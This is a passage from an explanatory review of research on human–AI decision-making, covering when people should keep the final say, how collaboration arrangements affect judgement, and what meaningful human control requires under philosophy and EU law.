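People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. A perfectly rational person would never do worse, because they could always copy the AI. Participants gave its estimates too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting any distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was evenly split, but this had little effect on the quality of their own information.

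In the puzzle and film experiments, by contrast, people followed a chatbot too readily. Perhaps a fluent answer with a reason is more persuasive than a probability alone. Professionals may also behave differently. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight because they distrusted it, and that they were not overconfident.

In a second experiment, 2,000 people each worked under several arrangements.

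| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Giving people the last word on every statement therefore lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with the best arrangement. Nearly all of the best arrangement's advantage came from sorting the cases. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain ones added 0.2 points, which could be chance. Agarwal and colleagues also found no advantage in hiding information from people to keep them working, whereas in Athey and colleagues' model a deliberately weaker AI is sometimes the better choice.

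People can also contribute to only part of a decision. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate about 3,400 machine-learning papers on ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. Their method then chose which aspects to send to human reviewers, favouring those that mattered most to the final score and on which the model's rating left the most doubt. With 20% to 30% of the human input, it predicted final scores about as well as with all of it. But a statistical model produced those predictions, so the reviewers supplied information without making the decision.

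### How better models change the sums

The accuracy lost by giving a human the last word depends on how the human and the AI compare, and AI has improved quickly. In the newer meta-analysis, generative AI alone clearly beat people alone on decision tasks, while they did about equally well on creation tasks. Agarwal and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of their statements. With web access, it was right 86.4% of the time.

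| Predicted accuracy | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that people decide in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

By this calculation, giving people the last word on everything lowers accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, up from 1.6. The best division still includes people, but it improves on Sol alone by less than half a point. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, which nobody has tested. People might overrule a model less if they know it is very good.

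Sol may also be better than its score. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that in 12, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even useful advice can make a decision worse. Suppose the parcel manager has read a traffic survey that favours a depot, and a model recommends the depot largely because of the same survey. The manager treats the recommendation as independent evidence and becomes more certain, although it adds almost nothing new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when the harm from this mistake outweighs the benefit of the advice.

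In their model, a person estimates an unknown number, such as how many minutes a depot would save. Let τ₀ be the amount of information available at the start, τH the amount the person adds and τA the amount the AI has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. A person working alone has an expected squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τH). A person who treats everything from the AI as new has an expected squared error of

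1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

The first term is what the error would be with no overlap, and the second is the penalty for overlap. For example, let τ₀ and τH both be 1 and let τA be 0.5. Without the AI's advice, the person's error is 0.50. If they already have 20% of the AI's information, its advice lowers the error to 0.43. If they already have 90% of it, the advice raises the error to 0.54. Even then, someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would gain slightly from the advice.

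In this model, the advice always helps when the overlap is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, but a stronger one may help. Above 75% in this example, either the person alone or the AI alone always does at least as well as the pair. Testing the AI by itself can't reveal this problem, because its accuracy doesn't measure how much of its information the person already has.

Amin and colleagues offer a theory without measurements, and the overlap will vary by field. It was probably small in the fact-checking experiment, where people's unaided assessments were weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones).

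A second source can be worth much more than it seems on its own if its evidence doesn't overlap with the first's. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it, and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%.

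### When different mistakes cancel out

Doctors and language models seem to make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 2,133 written case descriptions with known answers. Each physician or model listed one or more possible diagnoses in order, and a formula gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources.

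Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. The five models together outperformed 85% of physicians, but adding physicians still improved the results. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models included it in 31% to 51% of those.

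This is good evidence that physicians knew things the models missed. It doesn't show that physicians should have the last word, because they never saw the models' answers and the formula made the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* adds that the study used written cases, not patients, and that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the best treatment.

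A clinician and a model may catch fewer of each other's mistakes once they see each other's answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the model answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Even if they answer separately, both can be wrong on the same cases if some cases are hard for everyone. In the paper's invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so both would be wrong in about 0.7% if their mistakes were independent. A hospital that found both wrong in 1.5% would be getting less protection from the second opinion than it expected.

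Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a procedure in which one person and an AI separately answer a yes-or-no question. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Every decision therefore has at least one person's approval, and the AI is overruled only when both people disagree with it.

Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m, and all their mistakes are independent. The procedure then beats the AI alone if

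h² / (h² + (1 − h)²) > m.

The left-hand side is the chance that two people who agree are right. If each person is right 80% of the time, that chance is 94%. An AI that is right 90% of the time is less accurate than this, so the procedure raises accuracy to 92.8%. If each person is right only 70% of the time, the chance is 84%, and the same procedure lowers accuracy to 86.8%. Leaving the last word to people therefore need not reduce accuracy, even when the AI is better than any one person, provided that the gap between them isn't too large.

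Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets, on skin cancer, fake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Researchers can calculate accuracy only if they know the right answers. Some of the questions that Riedl and Weidmann analysed were about moral reasoning, and even those had an official answer. But if a depot speeds up deliveries and forces drivers to start at four in the morning, there is no official answer for how to weigh one against the other. A manager who turns down the fastest plan would score worse on a test of delivery times, but perhaps had a good reason to turn it down. Managers can also appeal to other values to excuse poor choices.

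People may also know things that the AI doesn't. In Zöller and colleagues' study, the models received the same case descriptions as the physicians, which made the comparison fair but left out anything a doctor might notice in the room. The parcel manager may know that the depot's landlord is about to sell. The manager could tell the model this, but only after realising that it matters, and some knowledge is confidential or hard to put into words. Experiments that give both sides the same information can therefore make leaving the last word to a human look less accurate than it is.

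Average accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI makes five mistakes in 100 decisions, four costing £1,000 each and one costing £50,000. A person with the last word makes nine mistakes, each costing £1,000. The person is less accurate but saves the company £45,000. This argument works only if the person catches the expensive mistake, and people often miss a model's errors.

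Responsibility is another reason to leave the final decision to a human. When a decision harms someone, they may want an explanation from a person who could have decided otherwise. The law sometimes requires a human decider for related reasons, regardless of accuracy. But someone whose authority is only formal can take the blame for a decision they barely influenced.

People also value deciding for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They found the point at which each participant was just willing to hand a decision to another participant. The same people then priced two gambles, one equivalent to keeping the decision and one to handing it over, with no decision attached. Most priced the second gamble higher, which means they had been giving up money to keep control. The other party was a person, so the value may differ when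 the alternative is a machine.

### If the AI is simply better

Suppose an AI is clearly more accurate than people at some task, and nobody can find a group of cases where people do better. The best argument for letting it decide is that mistakes usually harm someone other than the person deciding. If a hospital makes 100,000 diagnoses a year, a loss of 3.7 percentage points in accuracy means 3,700 more wrong ones. A doctor may value having the last word, but that doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis. People would also keep some control, since they could still choose the goal, decide which cases the AI handles and withdraw it if results got worse.

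The best argument for leaving the last word to a human is that a machine judged better than people was judged on past cases, by a measure somebody chose. If conditions change, or the measure was poor, the machine may repeat the same mistake until a person notices. Someone who reviews individual cases might notice sooner than someone who reads a quarterly report. The mistake could also affect many organisations if they use the same model. When a decision mainly affects the person making it, such as whether to change career, choosing for oneself can be part of what makes the result good.

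For frequent decisions with clear results that mostly affect other people, the argument for letting the machine decide seems stronger. An organisation can watch for changing conditions by checking a random sample of cases, without letting people overrule the machine in every case. The argument is much weaker for the parcel company's depot. The company will open only one, it has no record of a model doing well on similar decisions, and part of the question is how to weigh an early start against faster delivery.

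## Which ways of working together preserve judgement?

Even if the parcel manager makes the decision about the depot, how the manager works with the model matters. The manager could read its ten suggestions straight away or think alone first. The model could rewrite the manager's rough idea or ask questions about it, and it could recommend an option or only supply evidence. Researchers have compared many of these arrangements in experiments, but they mostly measured the quality of the work or how much people felt it was theirs, not whether a person's own judgement changed the result.

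### Starting alone or starting with the model

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. A company that had polluted the local water offered to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision, using seven documents, some more reliable than others. Depending on their group, they could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

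Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's reliability. They lost points for invented content, writing errors and repetition.

| Average score | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Essay, 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
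| Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Gap between arguments for and against, 30 minutes | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

People with 10 minutes did better with the chatbot from the start, while people with 30 minutes did better if they started alone. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between particular groups are less certain. With 10 minutes, early or continuous access clearly beat late access, but neither clearly beat having no chatbot. With 30 minutes, any single difference between two groups' essay scores could be due to chance.

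The extra time seems to have helped mainly the people who began alone. With 30 minutes instead of 10, they made about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them. People who began with the chatbot made almost no more. They also remembered less of what they had read, although this was clear only for those who had the chatbot throughout.

People with late access to the chatbot scored no higher on their essays than people with no chatbot, but late access made their essays less one-sided. Eight of the 48 people in the late-access group first argued only against the company's offer. After consulting the chatbot, these eight added an average of about two arguments for it. A manager could use a model in the same way, by drafting the case for a depot and then asking the model what the draft leaves out.

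Starting alone takes time. People with early access and 10 minutes scored about two-thirds as high as people who worked alone for 30 minutes. The score counts arguments, so it can't show whether anyone made a better decision about the water.

In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that early help from GPT-4 gave better results. They asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, over two rounds of five to seven minutes. Some people saw two or three GPT-4 suggestions in the first round, some saw them only in the second, and some never saw any. Three experts rated the final ideas for creativity on a seven-point scale.

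Both groups that saw suggestions early scored higher than those that saw them late, and people who saw none scored lowest. The highest average was 6.0, for people who saw early suggestions labelled as AI-generated, and the lowest was 4.9, for people with no suggestions. But the early groups' ideas also stayed closer to GPT-4's suggestions than the ideas of people who saw the suggestions late and changed direction in the second round.

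The two experiments may not conflict, because Fan and colleagues' participants had little more than 10 minutes in total, close to the hurried condition in the essay experiment. The early groups also had the suggestions for twice as long. The suggestions had scored 5.3 in an earlier rating, so people could have raised their scores just by adopting them.

### Who develops the idea

*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) compares a model that takes over an idea with one that leaves the work to the person. In the first experiment, 486 people looked for new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. All the AI versions used GPT-4.1.

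In one version, people wrote an idea of at most ten words and the model developed it in a single step. In another, the model offered suggestions that people could use to improve the idea themselves. In a third, the model used analogies and facts about car sensors to open up alternatives, then asked questions about the one the person picked. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot or no model. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the results.

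| Average | Model rewrites | Model asks | Model suggests | Ordinary chatbot | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the idea | 3.11 | 2.96 | 2.78 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Variety within the group | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 41 | 60 | 58 | 50 | 57 |

Only the model that rewrote people's ideas and the one that asked questions clearly improved quality over working without a model. Rewriting also made the ideas more alike than people's first attempts, while questions made them more varied. According to the paper's abstract, human-led work in general produced better ideas, but the model that made suggestions did not clearly improve on working without one in either experiment.

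The version that used questions therefore gave most of the gain in quality without the loss of variety, but participants rated it about as demanding as working alone. In a sample of 20 conversations with the model that rewrote ideas, 90% of the people accepted its rewrite without developing it further.

In the second experiment, 640 people invented products for university students, and students rated them. The results for quality were similar, and rewriting and questions each raised it by about half a standard deviation. Maier and colleagues added a version in which the model offered several suggestions at each of two stages and people chose among them, much as the parcel manager does.

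Choosing from the model's suggestions raised quality by 0.39 standard deviations compared with having no model. The ideas were also about as varied as those from people who had answered questions, but people's sense of ownership was 1.33 standard deviations lower. Choosing from suggestions therefore worked well for someone who only wants a good product. The lower ownership doesn't prove that people had less influence over the result, but it fits with how little of each idea they had written.

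Experiments on poetry suggest that editing a model's work can also lower quality. According to *Who Leads the Design?*, an article in the architecture magazine ArchUp, McGuire and colleagues (2024) gave some people a complete AI-written poem to edit. Professional poets rated the edited poems less creative than poems people had written alone. In a second experiment, people chose the concept, wrote the first line and then took turns with the AI, and their poems were as good as those written alone.

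Editing AI drafts probably led to worse poems but better car ideas because the drafts differed in quality. The AI's unedited poems ranked last, so the editors had improved a poor draft, but not to the standard they might have reached alone. GPT-4.1's versions of the car ideas were already good. If this explanation is right, editing will look better on tests of quality as models improve, even if people contribute no more than before.

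McGuire and colleagues also found that the editors had less confidence in their own creativity, and that this statistically explained their lower ratings. A manager who only corrects a model's plans might also come to doubt that they could write one.

### How consultants worked when nobody told them how

Outside an experiment, people choose their own way of working. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) describe how 244 consultants used GPT-4 to work out which brand a company should back and to write a memo to its chief executive. All had the same task and tools, but the researchers identified three styles of working from nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model.

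| Style | Share | How they worked | Skills gained, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Used the model at every step, questioning and refining its answers | How to work with AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Ran the analysis themselves and used the model for particular tasks | Knowledge of the field |
| Self-automators | 27% | Gave the model the whole job and changed little or nothing | Neither |

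Centaurs recommended the right brand most often, and both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs asked the model to check its own work and then accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer, so a long and critical conversation did not always prevent mistakes. Checking the answer against something other than the model might have worked better.

The consultants chose their own styles, so this is weak evidence that the style caused the accuracy. Better analysts may have felt less need for help, and telling a self-automator to work like a centaur might not make them more accurate. There were also only about 34 centaurs. Candelon and colleagues do not describe a later test without AI, which would be needed to show that anyone gained a lasting skill.

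More than a quarter of these professionals handed over the whole task, even though they knew researchers were assessing their work. Candelon and colleagues also point out that a company can't detect this by counting edits. A cyborg who accepts the tenth version of a memo and a self-automator who accepts the first are both recorded as approving the model's text unchanged.

### Making people stop and think

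If people often leave too much to AI, a company could design its software to slow them down. Doctors already use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. These measures are called cognitive forcing because they make people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), well before today's chatbots.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, made suggestions. Some people saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used versions designed to make them think, which required them to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to get it.

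| Identified the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did far better on those questions, so forcing removed less than half of the harm. It also brought no overall gain. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people identified the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with forcing. This loss was smaller than the gain when the AI was wrong, but the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions.

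Forcing is therefore most useful where a missed error does much more harm than a rejected good suggestion. People may resist it, though, because they found the forcing versions more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more from forcing.

A newer test with generative AI is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and the draft the AI had written from it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step.

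Before giving feedback, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. This was the only clear difference in acceptance, so neither question was clearly better than asking nothing, and combining them did not help. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than asking nothing, which contradicts the simple averages. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its staff might pick the one with which people accepted more faulty drafts.

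A forced pause helps some people catch some errors, but the benefit depends heavily on what people do during the pause. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study could work out the answer from a photograph, but a manager who knows nothing about depots could wait 30 seconds and still have no answer to compare with the model's.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach, evaluative AI, which removes the recommendation. The software may rule out unlikely options or help generate new ones, but the person decides which to explore and then asks for the evidence for and against each one. A manager who favours a night shift would see what supports it and what counts against it, instead of an explanation of why the model recommended a depot.

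Two tests of this idea gave conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high from six facts about it. Those who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than those who got either a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. They also relied less on the AI, although they rejected slightly more good advice than people who got a recommendation.

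In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), people estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each. One group could click to see the evidence on either side, and another had no AI. The group that could see the evidence used it only superficially, and decided more slowly than the group with no AI without deciding noticeably better.

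Kornowicz's participants had more facts to consider and saw evidence only if they asked for it, while Le and colleagues showed some from the start. Four estimates per person is also a small sample. The method probably helps people who are willing to read the evidence and can weigh it. In both experiments the evidence came from a statistical model of known data. A language model can write a plausible argument for and against almost anything, so the manager would also have to check whether the evidence is true.

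### Cheaper checking

People are more likely to check a claim if checking takes seconds. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reading aid for court judgments, which are long and hard to follow for people without legal training. It shows an AI-generated summary, a timeline and a map of the court's reasoning, each linked to passages in the judgment. Sixteen people read one judgment with it and another as an ordinary PDF.

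They finished 29% faster with the aid, in 10.4 minutes instead of 14.7, and reported a lower workload. They also felt that they understood the decision much better. Their scores on a comprehension test rose from 7.8 to 8.8 out of 10, but the group was too small to tell whether this was a real gain or chance.

Chen and colleagues argue that keeping someone "in the loop" is not enough if challenging the AI takes too much effort. Their experiment supports the claim that links make reading quicker, but it did not test whether readers would follow the links and find errors planted in the summaries. Links protect only readers who open them, and they could even make matters worse, since doctors in an earlier experiment resisted a model's wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation.

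When the same 16 people later read a third judgment with DeepSeek, a general chatbot, several had trouble knowing what to ask. One said that without having read a similar case first, "I would have been like a headless fly". A manager who has thought about deliveries before opening the model would at least know which of its claims to question.

### Questions before the model produces anything

Software can also start by asking the user questions. According to MIT Sloan, Kellogg suggests that companies consider requiring employees to answer set questions before they start a conversation with AI.

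Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built a tool for making images, stories and videos. Before it generates anything, users answer questions about ambiguities in their request and see what the tool has assumed. Someone who requests a cat hosting a party can see that the tool has added a patio, and can remove it. Users can answer any question with "You Decide", which leaves that choice to the model.

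Eight of the researchers' colleagues tried the tool, and all said the questions gave them a greater sense of agency than their usual AI tools did. One said the questions revealed details they had not thought through. Another felt no ownership of the result, because they had spent the whole session choosing between the tool's options and no longer knew whether the result was what they wanted.

The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so it shows only how some people felt. But the second participant's complaint points to a difference between open and multiple-choice questions. A manager who is asked "What would make a faster delivery worth paying for?" has to think of an answer, while one who is asked "Do you want a depot, a night shift or lockers?" can just pick from the options given.

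### The delivery decision as a procedure

These results suggest a way for the parcel manager to work, although nobody has tested it as a whole. The figures in this example are invented.

1. **Write down the goal and a standard.** Before opening the model, the manager writes that a plan must cut average delivery time by a tenth, cost no more than £60,000 a year and not require any driver to start before six.

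2. **List options without the model.** The manager thinks of a night shift and of splitting the longest route. The drivers, asked separately, say they lose most time on customers who are out, and suggest parcel lockers at railway stations.

3. **Ask the model for questions, then for different options.** It asks whether the manager cares about the average delivery or the slowest ones. The manager then asks for plans unlike those on the list, from the point of view of a night-shift courier, a customer and a rival company. Of the ten it gives, six are new, including the depot.

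4. **Compare the options on the same terms.** Three plans seem to meet the standard: the lockers, the depot and the split route. The manager asks for the evidence for and against each, with a source for every important figure. The model's case for the depot depends on saving each van 40 minutes a day. The company's own tracking data suggests 15, which is too little to meet the target. The lockers still meet it, and the split route would save less for the same money.

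5. **Record the reason.** The manager writes that lockers won because failed deliveries waste more time than distance does, and that the depot would have won if it had really saved 40 minutes. The note also predicts that a third of customers will use the lockers by March.

6. **Review the outcome.** In March the manager compares the prediction with what happened, and does the same for the model's figures.

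Some of these steps have much better support than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Goal and standard first | Reasoned, from the mathematics of acceptance standards |
| Own options first | Partly tested. It seems to help when there is enough time, while early AI suggestions gave better-rated ideas in short sessions |
| Questions from the model | Tested. Questions raised the quality of ideas in both of Maier and colleagues' experiments |
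| Varied options from the model | Tested for the variety of the list, but not for the quality of the final choice |
| Evidence for and against | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Checking important figures at their source | Reasoned. Links make reading faster, but nobody has shown that they help people catch errors |
| Recording the reason | Reasoned |
| Reviewing the outcome | Partly tested. Immediate feedback helped people reject wrong answers to puzzles, but a depot or a set of lockers gives one slow result |

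Recording the reason for a decision takes a few minutes and preserves information that the decision alone does not. If the manager also notes what would have changed their mind, a colleague can see whether the manager's judgement affected the result. Recording a prediction makes it harder to claim later that things went as expected. The note is much less useful if the manager asks the model to write it, because it would then record the model's reasons.

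Following all six steps might take a day, which is reasonable before signing a ten-year lease but excessive for choosing a locker colour. If the manager has only ten minutes, the essay experiment suggests using the model from the start. Even then, the manager has time to write down the standard first and check the one figure the choice depends on.

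## What counts as meaningful human control, and is it met in practice?

A manager who spends a day on those six steps clearly makes the decision about the depot. Many people who approve a machine's proposals have much less time and no say in how they work, yet their employer may describe them as the human who decides. Philosophers and lawmakers have tried to set out how much such a person must contribute to count as making the decision.

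The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, and it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins its philosophical account with reasons why being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone may be able to stop a system but lack the information to know when they should, or their only job may be to press a button whenever a light comes on.

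Their account sets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that a system, which can include the people and procedures around the software, must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the outcome would have been different too. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of its wolf photos had snow. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a model might recommend a depot only because articles about deliveries often mention depots. The advice could be right for the parcel company, but the model would have given the same advice to a company with no use for a depot.

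The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This person doesn't have to be present when the system acts. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for an accident because of the earlier choice to drink.

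A system can be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves its individual actions, as long as it responds to the reasons of its designers, lawmakers or other relevant people. A system under such control can still be used wrongly, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack.

### Approving one proposal a minute

An employee of the parcel company might approve or reject a model's decisions on compensation claims at a rate of one a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. The model proposes to refuse a claim for a late parcel because the customer gave the wrong house number. The parcel contained medicine, and the company makes exceptions for medicine. Under the tracking condition, the medicine should change the outcome. It will if the employee has time to read the customer's message or if the model itself picks out medical parcels, but not if the model's summary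 leaves out the contents and the employee reads nothing else.

A quick approval doesn't by itself show that control is missing, because a minute is plenty of time to compare two tracking numbers. But *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a pace far beyond human capabilities. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often have incomplete information and tend to passively accept a system's output. The company could test whether the employee's review is effective by inserting proposals that contain a clear reason for refusal and counting how many the employee stops. If the employee approves them all, the review probably doesn't change the outcomes.

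The tracing condition can fail even if everyone is competent. The employee may know customers will blame them for a bad refusal, but not what the model's summaries leave out. The developers may know what the summaries leave out, but assume the employee catches the exceptions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it, and call the result a responsibility gap because no single person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

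The company could close this gap without slowing the employee down by appointing a supervisor who knows the model's weak points, answers for the results and can stop the model from handling whole categories of claims. A company can therefore pass the philosophical test because the supervisor has control, even though the employee who approves each claim decides almost nothing.

The test also doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the test may disagree about whether a system passes it. The company and its customers could easily differ over the claim for the late medicine.

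### What EU law requires of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns similar ideas into legal duties for high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The article would not normally cover a plan for a depot, but it would probably cover a model that ranked applicants for driving jobs.

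Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

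These duties mostly concern what overseers can do. An employee with 480 cases a day could have training, a warning about automation bias and a button for overriding the model, and still approve everything. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum rate of missed errors, though a regulator might still argue that such oversight isn't effective. Awareness of the risk seems to be a weak safeguard. Doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course still did worse when a model's advice contained errors, and warning writers about an assistant's slant did not protect them from it.

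Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

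One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The law presumes that a system that meets these standards complies with the corresponding rules, so the standards could eventually settle what effective oversight means. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendment only provided more time.

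### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that another law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

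A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each decision. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that token approval is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. Someone whose loan application had failed asked for details of their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The judges also saw a possible gap in legal protection if only the lender's refusal counted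 as the decision, because the agency would escape the rule and the bank might be unable to explain the score.

Under the ruling, real authority therefore matters as well as formal authority. By the same reasoning, a software company's ranking of job applicants could count as a decision if employers nearly always followed it. But the court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much, and a high rate of agreement can be misleading, because someone who applies a firm acceptance standard may also approve almost everything. It would be more informative to check what a bank does when it has a good reason to depart from the score.

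For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about their dealings with AI systems. The five bank employees among them had to explain loan refusals to customers, although an automated system had made the decisions. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain answerable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. The doctors they interviewed, by contrast, still made the final decision and answered for it. The sample is too small to show how common either arrangement is.

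### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found two problems. People generally can't do what the policies require of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies also make faulty systems easier to defend, because a government agency can answer its critics by saying that an official makes the final decision. If something then goes wrong, the official may take the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the software.

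Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Some legal scholars reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies several others, such as treating the people affected with dignity or deliberately slowing a process down, and calls on lawmakers to specify which job the human is there to do. For example, an official who can't find a statistical error may still be able to listen to someone explain why they missed a payment.

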